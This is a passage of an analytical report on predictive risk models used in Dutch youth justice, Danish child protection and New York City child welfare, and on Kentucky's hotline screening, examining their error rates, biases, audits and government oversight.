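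The ministry's own evidence showed that the model's predictive accuracy had fallen from "good" by international standards, when the university built it, to "acceptable" in a study completed in 2023. The ministry aims to check each of its youth-justice tools every five years, but problems with the supply of data delayed this study, which began in 2019. Its author, Claudia van der Put, had also developed the model, so the study was not an outside audit. She did report the decline, however, and a committee of outside experts appointed by the ministry reviewed the work.

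When MPs asked for the percentage of false positives, Struycken gave none. He said that the model sorted people into three groups instead of making a yes-or-no prediction, and that an intervention might have prevented an offence. His successor, A.C.L. Rutte, gave a figure ten months later in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026). Of all the young people scored, 13% had a medium or high score and no recorded reoffending within three years. If the police scored 20,000 people a year, that would be 2,600 wrongful flags a year.

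This 13% is a share of all the young people rated, not of those flagged. If the model rated 40 of every 100 young people medium or high, about a third of its flags were wrong. If it rated 20 of every 100 medium or high, about two thirds were wrong. Rutte did not report how many young people were flagged or how many of those rated low reoffended.

Rutte argued that false positives are a poor measure for this kind of tool, because a high-risk person who does not reoffend was not necessarily misjudged. He is right about individuals. If the model gives 100 young people a 70% risk and 30 of them do not reoffend, the estimate was accurate. But the ministry could test the estimates by publishing how many people in each of the 20 groups reoffended. Rutte also pointed out that much youth crime goes undetected, so the true share of wrongful flags is probably lower. By the same reasoning, the model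 missed more future offenders than were recorded.

Inspectors from outside the probation service have since examined its algorithms for adults. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), they found that the system, which the service uses in some 44,000 cases a year, is wrong 20% of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with the 13%, but the inspection shows that the government can have such tools checked by people who neither built nor use them.

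### The government's promises and what followed

Struycken kept the model in use until a revised version was ready, which he expected by the end of 2025. The organisations in the meeting wanted to keep it, and the expert committee warned of tunnel vision if it were dropped. He promised new instructions for staff in the meantime. The revised version would have a new statistical model and new boundaries between the groups, and the researchers would re-examine the variables for sex and household members because of possible discrimination. He also promised the model's first privacy assessment and an assessment of its effect on human rights.

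The Dutch data-protection authority had published five conditions for automated risk selection in October 2024. An organisation must investigate and counter the risk of discrimination, keep checking for it, and have a person weigh the result before it has consequences. Selection must not automatically lead to other serious effects, and the people selected must be able to find out about it. Struycken concluded that the model largely met these conditions, though he noted that they were written for general privacy law and police data fall under a separate act.

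His own account gives reason to doubt that the first and last conditions were met. The researchers were still studying possible discrimination while the police kept scoring people, and only young people whom the Board investigated learned their score, some time after the meeting. He promised to tell everyone. He also acknowledged that local agencies had used scores for purposes the rules did not allow, and said the police had stopped this.

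Parliament adopted Lahlah's motion on 8 September 2025. The motion called on the government to find out how many young people had wrongly received a high score, to discuss the risks with the data-protection authority and to evaluate the model's use. Rutte responded in January 2026 with the 13% figure and committed to evaluating the new version regularly. He wrote only that talks with the data-protection authority could be one of the measures.

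By then the police had stopped using the old model, but the new one was not ready. Rutte wrote that building an accurate and ethical tool and preparing for new AI rules required more time. He also referred to when development resumes, so work appears to have paused. The privacy assessment and the plan to inform every young person depended on the new version, so both were delayed too.

Since December 2025, the meeting has instead received the number of offences of which the young person was a suspect in the past five years, with advice on whether this calls for a longer assessment. The count leaves out sex, household members and incidents in which the young person was a victim or witness, and a lawyer can check it much more easily than a group number. It still counts suspicions rather than convictions. Rutte cited research showing that earlier offences are among the best predictors of later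 ones, but he gave no error rates for the count.

The government had acted faster on an earlier police tool. In August 2023 the police dropped a model for predicting violent behaviour within days of a Follow the Money investigation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023).

### When the score is too high

Suppose the boy in the fourth row of the table has stolen a pair of headphones. His father has since stopped drinking, and the boy is doing well at school. The people at the meeting see a red 16, and the prosecutor decides to prosecute and asks the Board to investigate.

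The Board's investigator interviews the boy and his parents and phones his school mentor. This is the best chance to correct the score, because the investigator learns things that aren't in the police database. If the Ritax shows few problems, the assessments end, and the Board can advise the prosecutor to send him to Halt. He has still had to answer questions about his family, friends and mental health over a theft that might otherwise have gone straight to Halt.

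If the investigator also overestimates the risk, perhaps influenced by the score, the boy may end up under supervision or in a behaviour programme. If he then stays out of trouble for three years, officials can credit the programme, and nobody has a reason to reopen the case. The boy, his parents and his lawyer are most likely to suspect a mistake, but under the old rules they learned the score only after the case had been decided at the meeting.

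### When the score is too low

Suppose the police arrest a 14-year-old girl for the first time, for carrying stolen phones. An older boyfriend makes her do it, and she is afraid to go home. The police have no earlier records on her or her household, so she falls into group 1, the lowest-risk group.

If she goes to Halt, staff spend about 20 minutes asking her and her parents about truancy, friends, drugs and supervision at home. The Algorithm Register's *Halt signalling tool* lists referral to help among the purposes of this questionnaire. The questionnaire might reveal the problem, although a girl who is afraid of her parents may not talk in front of them. If the prosecutor deals with her case without Halt or the Board, nobody uses another tool.

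If she steals again and the police catch her, there is a victim and a new file. If the police class both offences as property crime without violence, she stays in group 1, because the model ignores a girl's repeat offences of the same type. But the police and the prosecutor can see from the file that the first score was too low, so they are much more likely to notice this error than a wrongful flag, where no new offence follows. That gives officials a reason to prefer high scores. If the girl does not reoffend but her boyfriend goes on abusing her, her low score will count as correct in the model's statistics.

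### A child in need of help or a future offender

Van der Put and Stams (2017), in *Preselect Zorg*, developed a second model from police data to help officers without clinical training decide which young people to refer to child-protection agencies. They built it on 2,000 young people and tested it on 2,000 others, and its AUC was 0.75. With both models in use, a police record of violence at home could therefore be treated as a sign that a child needs help and also as a sign that the same child will offend.

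Since October 2024 the Board has used a model called Module Zorg ("care module") to look for worrying situations at home. Its builders tested which Ritax answers were associated with child-protection measures or residential care, so its proxy outcome is again a decision by the authorities. The module uses answers staff have already entered in the Ritax, so it covers only young people who get that assessment. In the example, the wrongly flagged boy would have his need for help assessed, but the girl would not.

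The same answers therefore produce both a risk profile for the criminal case and an estimate of the need for protection. The questions cover the severity of conflicts at home, so a boy who tells the investigator that his father hits him may get help, but his answer may also raise his risk profile. Struycken's defence that the score helps to find a suitable intervention is stronger when the result is support that the family wants than when it is supervision as part of a sentence, because the boy then bears a burden partly for what his father did.

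A child-protection concern can lead to voluntary help or, if a family court agrees, to compulsory supervision of the family, which the parents can contest. In the criminal case, the young person can contest the evidence and appeal against the sentence. Neither route lets anyone challenge the police score itself. Struycken saw no need for a right to object, arguing that officials never decided on the score alone. Whether they did also matters under European law on profiling. A school's liaison officer who knows the child as a possible victim does not take part in the meeting, so the participants hear about this only if the Board or the police already know.

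Amsterdam drew on another Dutch police model, ProKid, for a list of teenagers who might become criminals. The model took into account whether someone had been the victim or witness of a crime. In 2016 a woman in the city learned from a letter that one of her sons was on the list, the NZ Herald reported. The government later told the Tweede Kamer that the police had used one version, ProKid Plus, only once, in July 2016, and were developing a different system for people up to the age of 23.

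## Denmark: a municipal scoring plan and a decision-support model tested by outside researchers

Danish municipalities run child welfare services, and four projects have tried to build predictive models for them. None was fully put into use, according to Ratner and Schrøder in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*. The best known is a plan by the municipality of Gladsaxe to search its records for young children in difficulty. Another project produced a research model that scores a child when somebody reports a concern. Outside researchers obtained that model's formula and found that a child's age could affect the score more than a report of abuse.

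### The plan in Gladsaxe

In 2016, staff in Gladsaxe, a municipality of about 70,000 residents, reviewed old cases and found that the municipality often identified struggling children only when they were eight to twelve, although separate departments had noticed signs earlier. *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* (Kristensen, 2022) reconstructs what happened next, using internal documents and 13 interviews with the municipality's politicians, directors and staff.

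The municipality wanted to combine its departments' records to find vulnerable children up to the age of six. Staff chose 44 possible warning signs, such as help from the educational psychology service. A statistical procedure would then compare children already known to be vulnerable with all other children in that age group to find which combinations of signs distinguished them. A member of staff would check each result and either delete it or ask the family for consent to open a case. If the family refused, staff would delete the record.

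Under this design, the overlooked children the plan was meant to find would have been in the comparison group, labelled as doing well, unless the municipality used records old enough to show which of them it identified later. The public debate hardly touched on this weakness.

The press described the plan as a points system. The Eticas Foundation, a group that examines algorithms, lists the values as 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for missing a doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for missing a dentist's appointment. On that scale, ten missed dental visits would count as much as a parent's mental illness.

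Kristensen writes that the model never used points and that the press had misunderstood it. He relied mostly on people who had worked on the project and had reason to play down any use of points, but the foundation's account is less reliable. It describes a national scheme for taking children into custody, but the council's plan was local and would have led to an offer of help. The municipality's director for children told Kristensen that the model changed during the project, so the points may come from an early draft.

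### The exemption, the critics and the stolen computer

Gladsaxe needed a legal exemption to combine records across departments. The interior ministry had made Gladsaxe a "free municipality" in 2016, which allowed it to apply for one, and the council approved the application in September 2017 by 24 votes to 1. The ministry rejected it that December but said it would try to allow such projects through a new data-protection act.

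The plan became national news in early 2018, when the government cited it as an inspiration for its policy on housing areas it called "ghettos". Critics compared it with Orwell's *1984*, East Germany and China. They objected to the surveillance, the lack of transparency and the risk of data misuse. One councillor worried that parents would turn away health visitors if they knew the visitors' notes fed the system. Those families would have fewer records, so the model would be more likely to miss their children.

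Lisbeth Zornig Andersen, a former chair of Denmark's children's council, thought the use of data should go further. The municipality's chief executive argued that leaving data unused was also an ethical choice when the data might reveal a child in serious trouble.

The data-protection act passed in May 2018 without the exemption, but the minister for children still supported the plan and Gladsaxe kept working on it. On 3 December thieves stole four computers from the town hall. One held a spreadsheet with about 20,000 national identity numbers. The spreadsheet had no direct connection to the project, but eleven days later Liberal Alliance, a party in the governing coalition, withdrew its support. The municipality shelved the project in January 2019.

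Councillors told Kristensen that they had approved the application because they supported its purpose, without fully understanding the method, and could not defend it when it was criticised. The model was unfinished, so it had no error rates. The director for children also said that a team of four was already reaching parents in the same situation as those the model might have found, and that none of several hundred families had refused help. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the municipality could find many of these families without scoring every child.

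### A score for each notification of concern

Danish professionals must notify the municipality when they are worried about a child, and caseworkers must check within 24 hours whether the child is in immediate danger. Notifications rose by 42% between 2015 and 2019, to about 138,000, according to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023). The centre belongs to Aarhus University. In 2017 it and VIA University College began developing a tool called Beslutningsstøtten, or Decision Support, which gives the caseworker a score from 1 to 10.

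The Danish model described in this report's first section is a later version of this tool. The developers trained the first version on notifications from 2014 and 2015. The proxy outcome was any of three events within six months: placement outside the home, a new notification classed as severe, or a serious preventive measure. In *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse*, Villumsen and Rosholm (2021) count respite stays with a foster family and a regular contact person for the child among the serious measures.

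The statistical procedure kept nine of about 300 variables. They were the child's age, the number of earlier notifications in the past 90 and 180 days, recent preventive measures, placements in the past year and past five years, and whether the new notification concerned a crime by the child, abuse of the child or a parent's substance abuse.

Silkeborg and Hjørring tried the tool on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. Caseworkers first assessed each notification as usual and rated their concern from 1 to 10. They then saw the tool's score and rated the case again. Many said they could not use a score that came without reasons.

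Caseworkers changed their ratings in 21% of cases, or about 44 of 208. Villumsen and Rosholm describe this as a very limited extent, but the figure suggests more deference than their wording does. The developers did not tell families about the trial or let them opt out. Their data-protection impact assessment covers the trial but dates from two years after it ended.

### How the outside researchers obtained the model

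Therese Moreau Hansen, Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara, who had no part in the project, audited the first version. They report in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024) that they obtained the model's structure, weights and score cut-offs through a freedom-of-information request. The project's lead researcher explained the training steps by email but declined to share the code and the evaluation results. Privacy rules prevented access to the training data.

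With the model's weights and cut-offs, the researchers could calculate scores for invented children. They changed one fact at a time, such as the child's age, to see how the score changed. This shows how the model treats different children, but it can't show how often the model was wrong about real ones.

### The formula applied to five children

With its constants added together, the model calculates a value for each child as follows:

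value = −0.0354 + 0.0112 × age + 0.0116 × notifications in the past 90 days + 0.0327 × notifications in the past 180 days + 0.1485 if the new notification concerns abuse of the child, or 0.1020 if it concerns a parent's substance abuse, or 0.0601 if it concerns a crime by the child

Earlier measures and placements add a little more. The tool then converts the value to a score. Values up to 0.009 score 1, values between 0.145 and 0.186 score 8, and values above 0.237 score 10.

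In one example, the auditors scored a newborn whose parent has a substance-abuse problem. They counted the new notification in the 90-day and 180-day totals, so the value is −0.0354 + 0.0116 + 0.0327 + 0.1020, or about 0.111, and the score is 6. A 17-year-old with no notifications gets −0.0354 + 17 × 0.0112, or about 0.155, and a score of 8.

In practice the tool would never score that 17-year-old, because it runs only when a notification arrives. The auditors also appear to have included the new notification in the count of recent notifications, while the model left it out. Children in the training data had an average of 0.49 notifications in the past 90 days, and the average would have been at least 1 if the new one were included. The table applies the formula to children with no earlier history, with and without counting the new notification.

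| Child and new notification | Score if the new notification counts | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn, parent's substance abuse | 6 | 4 |
| One-year-old, physical or sexual abuse | 8 | 6 |
| Two-year-old, neglect | 2 | 1 |
| 12-year-old, skipping school | 7 | 5 |
| 17-year-old, skipping school | 9 | 8 |

The correction strengthens the auditors' finding. A 17-year-old reported for the first time for missing school scores 8, while a one-year-old reported for the first time as physically or sexually abused scores 6. Being 17 adds 0.19 to the value, more than a report of abuse does. Every child over 13 scores at least 6 on age alone.

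The two-year-old matches a real case from the trial, in which a child of that age was reported for suspected neglect. The caseworker rated the concern at 9, and the tool gave a 1. The formula has no term for neglect, so any two-year-old with no earlier history would have received a 1 whatever the notification contained. The caseworker kept the 9. In another case, a 16-year-old reported for a crime scored 10, and the caseworker raised the rating from 4 to 8. Hansen and colleagues had no information about what happened to either child.

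The auditors attribute the age effect mainly to older children being reported and placed more often. Very young children can't tell a teacher what is happening at home, so fewer records exist about them. The model may therefore have predicted its proxy outcome reasonably well but still done badly at ranking children by the danger they faced.

The 1-to-10 scale could also mislead. Each score covers a tenth of the predictions, so a 10 means only that the child is in the top tenth. The score is based on a rough estimate of the chance that one of the three events will follow, and an estimate of about 24% is enough for a 10. Half of the caseworkers' own ratings were 5, 6 or 7, so their numbers did not mean the same thing as the tool's.

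### Leakage from the test data

The developers put all their variables on a common scale, using averages from the whole data set, before setting aside 30% of the notifications for testing. The test cases therefore influenced the averages used in training. Statisticians call this leakage, and it can make a model look better than it is.

Hansen and colleagues cite research in which similar errors inflated the AUC by as much as 0.35, but the effect here was probably tiny. A linear regression makes the same predictions whatever scale its variables are on, so the error could affect only the earlier step that chose the nine variables. With about 120,000 notifications, the averages would also have been almost the same without the test cases.

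Their other objection concerns the outcome. A severe notification was one of the three events the model predicted, and the type of the new notification was an input. If the developers counted only later notifications as outcomes, this is ordinary forecasting, not leakage. Even then, the model partly predicted which children somebody would report again. The auditors also found that poorer municipalities started more preventive measures, and they expected poorer families to get higher scores as a result.

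The only accuracy figure the auditors obtained was an AUC of about 75%, for a version that preceded the trial. They doubted that AUC was a suitable measure, partly because they estimated from national statistics that about 70% of the training cases had the outcome. The model's formula suggests that only about 12% of the notifications ended in one of the three events. Its constant was 0.1175, and the constant in a linear regression equals the average outcome when the variables are measured from their averages. The auditors' concern about AUC still applies when the outcome is this uncommon.

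### The developers' answer and the model's status

The developers had replaced the audited version by the time the audit appeared. Villumsen and colleagues call age the most important bias they identified, and trace it to the Danish practice of placing mostly teenagers in care. The new version ranks each child only against others of the same age, so a child who scores 10 is in the top tenth of reported children of that age. The 2023 project description already mentioned an age correction. Hansen and colleagues cite that document, but wrote that it was unknown whether the developers had dealt with the problem.

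The change removes teenagers' advantage in the ranking. But because placement is more common at some ages, a 10 for a 15-year-old and a 10 for a six-year-old now mean different chances of placement. Villumsen and colleagues say the model meets a fairness test that requires the same score to mean the same placement rate in every group, but it can't meet that test for age.

The new version also separates the training and test cases more convincingly. It uses notifications about 63,303 children for training and 27,341 for testing. These add up to the 90,644 children in the sample, so no child is in both groups, though siblings could still be split between them.

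The developers' main argument for the tool is that it gave high scores to most of the children whom caseworkers had missed. In *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024) look at notifications after which caseworkers took no measures within four months. They count 15.2% of these as missed cases because an intervention followed soon afterwards. The situation in some of these families may have worsened only later.

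According to the paper, 6.9% of notifications were followed by placement within a year, the outcome the tool now predicts. Even if all those children had scored 10, at least three in ten scores of 10 would have been wrongful flags by that measure. The real share must be considerably higher, since no model ranks children that well.

Two years before the audit was published, the project team dropped both the second trial and a planned randomised trial because of legal doubts. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022) explains that independent legal experts doubted whether testing on real cases was lawful. The tool collects the same facts about every family, while the law expects an authority to gather only what the particular case calls for. The law firm Poul Schmith, the Danish government's legal adviser, saw no need for changes, but the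 team decided to be cautious.

The researchers used invented test cases instead, in a project due to end in late 2024. Villumsen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no public or private body used the model when handling cases.

### What the auditors could see and the caseworkers could not

The caseworker who handled the two-year-old's case could see that a score of 1 did not fit a report of suspected neglect, but could not know that the formula ignored neglect or that the next toddler would get the same score. Each worker saw only a few of the 208 cases, and the scores came without reasons. The auditors never saw a child or a case file, but they could find the whole pattern by running every age and type of notification through the formula.

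The caseworkers knew things the auditors couldn't learn, such as what the notification said and what the home was like. Before building the model, the developers interviewed caseworkers in four municipalities about how they made decisions, but Hansen and colleagues report that caseworkers saw the model only once it was finished. If some had tried the formula on a dozen familiar cases before then, they would probably have noticed the low scores for small children.

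The auditors needed only nine weights, the averages behind them and a list of cut-offs to expose the age problem. They would have needed the test data with outcomes to measure missed cases and wrongful flags, and the code to check properly for leakage. Sekara, Thorsen and Sinatra (2023) note in *Algorithmic Fairness* that the kind of audit possible depends on access to code, data and model. In Illinois, a records request for the vendor's model produced only a letter and two redacted contracts. The American Civil Liberties Union's audit in Pennsylvania, like the Danish one, concentrated on design choices.

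Two of the Danish auditors have since presented their findings to Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, according to *Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara talk at Rigsrevisionen*, a post by their research group, NERDS. They also recommend that outsiders review such models during development, before anyone uses them on children.

The new version would be harder to audit in the same way because it combines many decision trees, so nobody can work out a score by hand from a short list of weights. An auditor would need a copy of the model to test it on invented children. The developers have declined to share details of this version with Hansen and colleagues. But Villumsen and Rosholm write that the finished algorithm is a mathematical formula containing no personal data, so the privacy rules that protect the training records are no reason to withhold it.

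## New York City: a model that selects cases for review, and the public auditors

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses a predictive risk model to choose which open investigations a second team will check, so the agency is already investigating a family when the model produces a score. Public information about the model comes mainly from the city's own disclosures, a state audit and journalists who obtained some of the agency's documents. In Kentucky, the legislature's staff have studied how the state turns away reports at its hotline, where screeners use a checklist instead of a predictive model.

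### What the model predicts

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) began using the model in May 2018. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's yearly list of such tools, describes it. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The investigation's score is the highest estimate for any child in it. ACS carries out about 50,000 investigations a year, but its quality-assurance unit can review only about 3,000 (6%), so it reviews those with the highest scores.

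The agency calls this outcome "severe harm", but it is an imperfect proxy for that. Substantiated physical abuse does not always involve a serious injury, and the outcome leaves out neglect, so a child who nearly starved would not count.

According to the news site Vice, the mayor appointed a new commissioner after the deaths of two young children whom ACS already knew. The new commissioner went ahead with predictive models, which the previous commissioner had been wary of. But the agency had started work on them before the change. According to Weiner and Chor's slide presentation on the ACS model, *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (2019), staff were choosing outcomes to predict in 2015 and 2016.

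### 279 variables

The city's disclosure lists the model's inputs as records of past and current involvement with child welfare, including time in foster care. Journalists obtained more detailed documents through a records request. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), the model uses 279 variables. They include earlier injuries that caseworkers found, the number and length of calls about a child, the ages of the siblings and the mother, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the family's neighbourhood. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) also lists the state of the home, how the family manages its money and whether a parent was abused as a child.

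ACS holds all of this in its own files, so the disclosure is accurate, but readers would not learn from it that a family's address affects its score. Earlier investigations also count, even if they ended without any finding. Jasmine Mitchell, a Brooklyn mother whom ACS investigated twice without substantiating anything, told The Markup that still being in the database felt permanent.

The predictors that Weiner and Chor presented in 2019 included the child's race. The agency's internal technical audit, which The Markup obtained, found that the model did not use race explicitly but did use "variables that may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)". Black families in the city are reported at seven times the rate of white families. A model without a race variable can still learn much of that difference from addresses and past reports.

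Published accounts differ on which cases the model was first trained on. Weiner and Chor, like The Markup, give the dates of the investigations as 2013 and 2014, while the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) gives April 2014 to April 2016. In 2025 ACS retrained the model on investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022, because policies and practice had changed. In August 2026, five months after the city disclosed the retraining, Defector still described the 2013–14 data.

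More recent data should help, but the test became easier. ACS tested the earlier version on cases from the year after its training data, but tested the new one on a fifth of the cases from the same eleven years as its training data. The new test therefore does not show how well the model performs after later changes, a problem that the English researchers blamed for some of their disappointing results. The disclosure states that no family appears in both the training and test data for two other ACS models, but does not state this for the new one.

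The retraining also used cases that the earlier model had selected for review after May 2018. The new model will have learned to give similar families higher scores if reviewers' extra scrutiny led to more substantiated allegations, and lower scores if the reviews prevented abuse.

### What reviewers do and who knows

The quality-assurance unit looks for gaps in required documents and practice, raises them with the field office and checks that staff have closed them. A senior specialist may also hold an "action meeting" and direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman told The Markup that these steps could include interviews with relatives and other contacts, referrals to services, and consultations with clinical experts or the agency's family-court lawyers.

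ACS does not show scores to investigators or even to the reviewers. It does not tell caseworkers, families or their lawyers when the model selects a case. Nila Natarajan, whose organisation represents parents in Brooklyn, said that nothing in the case files her office receives from ACS suggests the use of such a tool. Several lawyers and advocates first heard of the tool from The Markup, although the agency had told state auditors that its advisory group included legal advocates and people who had been through the system.

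Hiding the score from caseworkers protects against some of the deference to scores that worries critics of hotline tools, but it protects less well once a review starts. The unit takes the highest-ranked cases, so a caseworker who knows this can infer a high score when the reviewers call. Anjana Samat, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Vice that being singled out in this way could pressure staff to substantiate an allegation.

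### How this use shifts the errors

A wrongful flag in New York brings more scrutiny to a family that ACS is already investigating. This is less intrusive than a new investigation, but it can mean more interviews, calls to a child's teacher and more chances for someone to record a concern. The review could also help a family, for example if the reviewer notices that the investigator has ignored evidence in the parents' favour. A case the model misses doesn't get the extra review, but the ordinary investigation continues. Caseworkers never see low scores, so they cannot be falsely reassured by them.

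The errors are frequent. Weiner and Chor gave a base rate of 5.7% and an example threshold that flagged the 15% of children with the highest scores. That threshold identified half of the children who met the outcome and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. The table applies these rates to 10,000 children, then estimates the errors if ACS reviews only the top 6%, as it does now. The estimate assumes that flags in the top 6% are right at least as often as flags in the top 15%, which any useful ranking should achieve. It also assumes that fewer than half of the flags in the top 6% are right, because the internal audit found that predictions for the selected cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct".

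| | Top 15% flagged | Top 6% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | about 1,420 | 600 |
| Children found who meet the outcome | 285 | 120 to 300 |
| Missed cases | 285 | 270 to 450 |
| Wrongful flags | about 1,130 | 300 to 480 |

On these figures, between half and four fifths of the reviews, or roughly 1,500 to 2,400 a year, concern families with no later substantiated allegation of abuse. The model also misses between 47% and 79% of the children it is meant to find. These estimates are rough because ACS reviews investigations rather than individual children and has since retrained the model. The agency could replace them with actual figures at any time.

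Before the model, ACS selected cases by simple criteria, such as a child under one year old or a caretaker who abused drugs or alcohol. The internal audit found that the model predicted past harm more accurately than these criteria. ACS also told the state auditors that the model was better than experienced caseworkers at identifying risk, with fewer wrongful flags and more equal results across racial groups. Both results come from the agency itself. If they are right, the model reduces both wrongful flags and missed children, because the number of reviews is fixed and each wrongly chosen family takes a place that could have gone to a child in danger.

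It is not known whether the extra review protects anyone. Kaufman said that ACS had not studied how it affects a case, including whether the child is removed, and that designing such an experiment was not feasible. The Colorado trial, which randomly hid the scores for half of the households, suggests that it is feasible. ACS could also study the effect without withholding a review from any child it thought was in danger. Because it can review only a limited number of cases, it could compare what happened to children just above the cutoff with what happened to those just below it, whose scores are almost the same.

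### From one model to six

ACS disclosed four tools for 2024 and six for 2025. One forecasts caseloads so that the agency can assign staff, and another ranks families at risk of homelessness to allocate 100 housing vouchers. Defector calls the tools a suite of surveillance, but that description fits these two less well than some of the others.

Two of the tools raise the same questions as the original model. Since February 2025, ACS has scored children in prevention services, the support that families receive while their children stay at home, to decide which planning conferences one of its own specialists should attend. Another model finds low-risk families who have been receiving these services for a long time. The city says this model helps managers understand how programmes use their capacity. If managers also used it to end services, a child wrongly rated low-risk would lose the family's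 existing support, which is worse than missing an extra review.

In 2025 the agency also began scoring cases in CARES, a gentler track it uses for some reports in place of an investigation. The model can now select families for review even after staff have judged them suitable for this track.

### The State Comptroller's audit in 2023

In February 2023 the office of Thomas DiNapoli, the State Comptroller and New York State's chief auditor, published an audit of how four city agencies had governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), the auditors examined ACS and the police, education and buildings departments, and found that none had formal policies for tracking the purposes or outcomes of its tools. Only ACS kept detailed records of its tools, and it had evidence that it had taken steps against bias.

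According to Vice, ACS told the auditors that it routinely tested the model for bias, but it could not produce logs of the tests or say how often it ran them or when it revised the model. It had guidelines, but no evidence that staff had to follow them as formal policy. ACS said it was making the guidelines formal and had addressed the auditors' concerns or was doing so.

The auditors also asked whether the public could review the model or complain about it. ACS replied that "there would be no basis for a complaint", because the model only selects cases for staff to review and does not make the final decision. Allegheny County gives a similar reason for withholding its scores. ACS's reply is reasonable as far as a court's decision goes, but a review can lead to additional interviews, and a family that does not know it was flagged cannot complain about the flag.

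The draft guidelines that Weiner and Chor presented in 2019 called for documents on the model's predictors, performance and uses to be available outside the agency. In May 2021 the journalist Feathers asked ACS for its list of variables and its accuracy studies (Feathers 2021, *Child welfare predictive analytics systems*). The agency extended its own deadline eleven times, the last time to 29 December 2022, then released twelve documents and withheld others as internal material. The Markup later obtained the technical audit.

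### What the city did about the recommendations

The Comptroller made three recommendations to the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which oversees AI policy for all agencies. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive summarises them as adopting a unified framework for AI, finding the gaps in existing policy, and setting policies to govern the use of AI. In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the auditors rated all three "partially implemented".

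The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started assessing tools for risk, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). But the assessments were optional for agencies, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. It still had no requirements for approving a tool, no procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

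A spokesperson for the technology office replied that the city's latest report documented a record number of tools, 86 compared with 55 the year before. That is progress in disclosure, but the list may still be incomplete. In 2020, agencies reported 23 tools and the city published only 16. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which by law must examine agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public, was due by June 2026. City Hall said in July that it had budgeted for six posts, but it had announced nothing further by the time of City & State's article.

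The Comptroller has found the same weakness in state agencies, which worked from a brief policy with little guidance and no inventory of their systems (*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads*, 2025).

### Kentucky's screened-out reports

Kentucky's problem is at the hotline. *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (Ladd, 2026) reports that dozens of children die or nearly die every year after the state has screened out an earlier report about them. *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026) describes one of them, an eight-year-old who weighed 22 pounds (about ten kilograms) when first responders found her in November 2023. A year earlier, the state had screened out a report that she had had infections and that nobody was bathing her properly.

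No predictive risk model made these decisions. Kentucky's screeners use the intake part of Structured Decision Making, a checklist common in American states. One part of the intake tool covers whether to accept a report and the other covers how urgently to respond, according to *C2.3 Acceptance Criteria*, a procedure of Kentucky's child-protection department (DCBS). The software recommends a decision based on the screener's answers, and staff make the final one. The department adopted related checklists for investigators in October 2022, but it is unclear whether screeners already had the intake checklist when they turned away the report about the girl.

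Kentucky's experience shows that a checklist and human judgement also miss children, which is part of the comparison that defenders of predictive models ask for, but it does not show that a model would have missed fewer.

### What Kentucky's legislative auditors counted

According to staff of the Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee (2024), the state accepted 45.7% of the 595,995 reports it received between 2018 and 2023. The share accepted fell from 51.1% in 2018 to 41.6% in 2023. Although the state received about 11,000 fewer reports in 2023 than in 2018, it screened out almost 4,000 more.

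In December 2025 the committee asked its staff for a limited study of the screening process, and it adopted the study on 8 October 2026. The study, the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, describes each step and gives figures for 2025. It also lists three common criticisms: the screening criteria are narrower than the law, the department does not link repeated reports, and the neglect questions fail to separate neglect from poverty. The committee asked only how the process works and how many reports pass through it, so the study was not designed to find out how many screened-out children later came to harm.

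Ladd's reporting works backward from children who died or nearly died to earlier reports about them. This method finds real missed cases, but the count alone does not show how well screeners choose. Suppose that in 2023 the state screened out about 57,700 reports and accepted 41,100, each about a different child. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 40 of the screened-out children and 80 of the others later died or nearly died. The rate would be 7 per 10,000 among the screened-out children and 19 per 10,000 among the others. The screeners would have picked out the more dangerous cases, yet a third of the deaths and near-deaths would still have followed a report they turned away.

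To work that out, auditors need data on both groups, with the reports about each child linked. If each call about a child sits in a separate record, nobody can reliably match a death to the earlier calls, and a screener who takes the fourth call may treat it as the first.

Auditors could also look for mistakes without waiting for a tragedy. They could draw 400 screened-out reports at random and ask experienced screeners, who do not know what happened next, to decide them again. If the reviewers would have accepted 20 of them, the state is probably turning away between about 1,800 and 4,400 reports a year that it should accept. The reviewers should judge each report against both the checklist and the law, because a screener can apply the checklist perfectly and still turn away a child whom the law covers. This method measures mistakes in applying the rules. Auditors would have to follow the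 children to learn how many came to harm.

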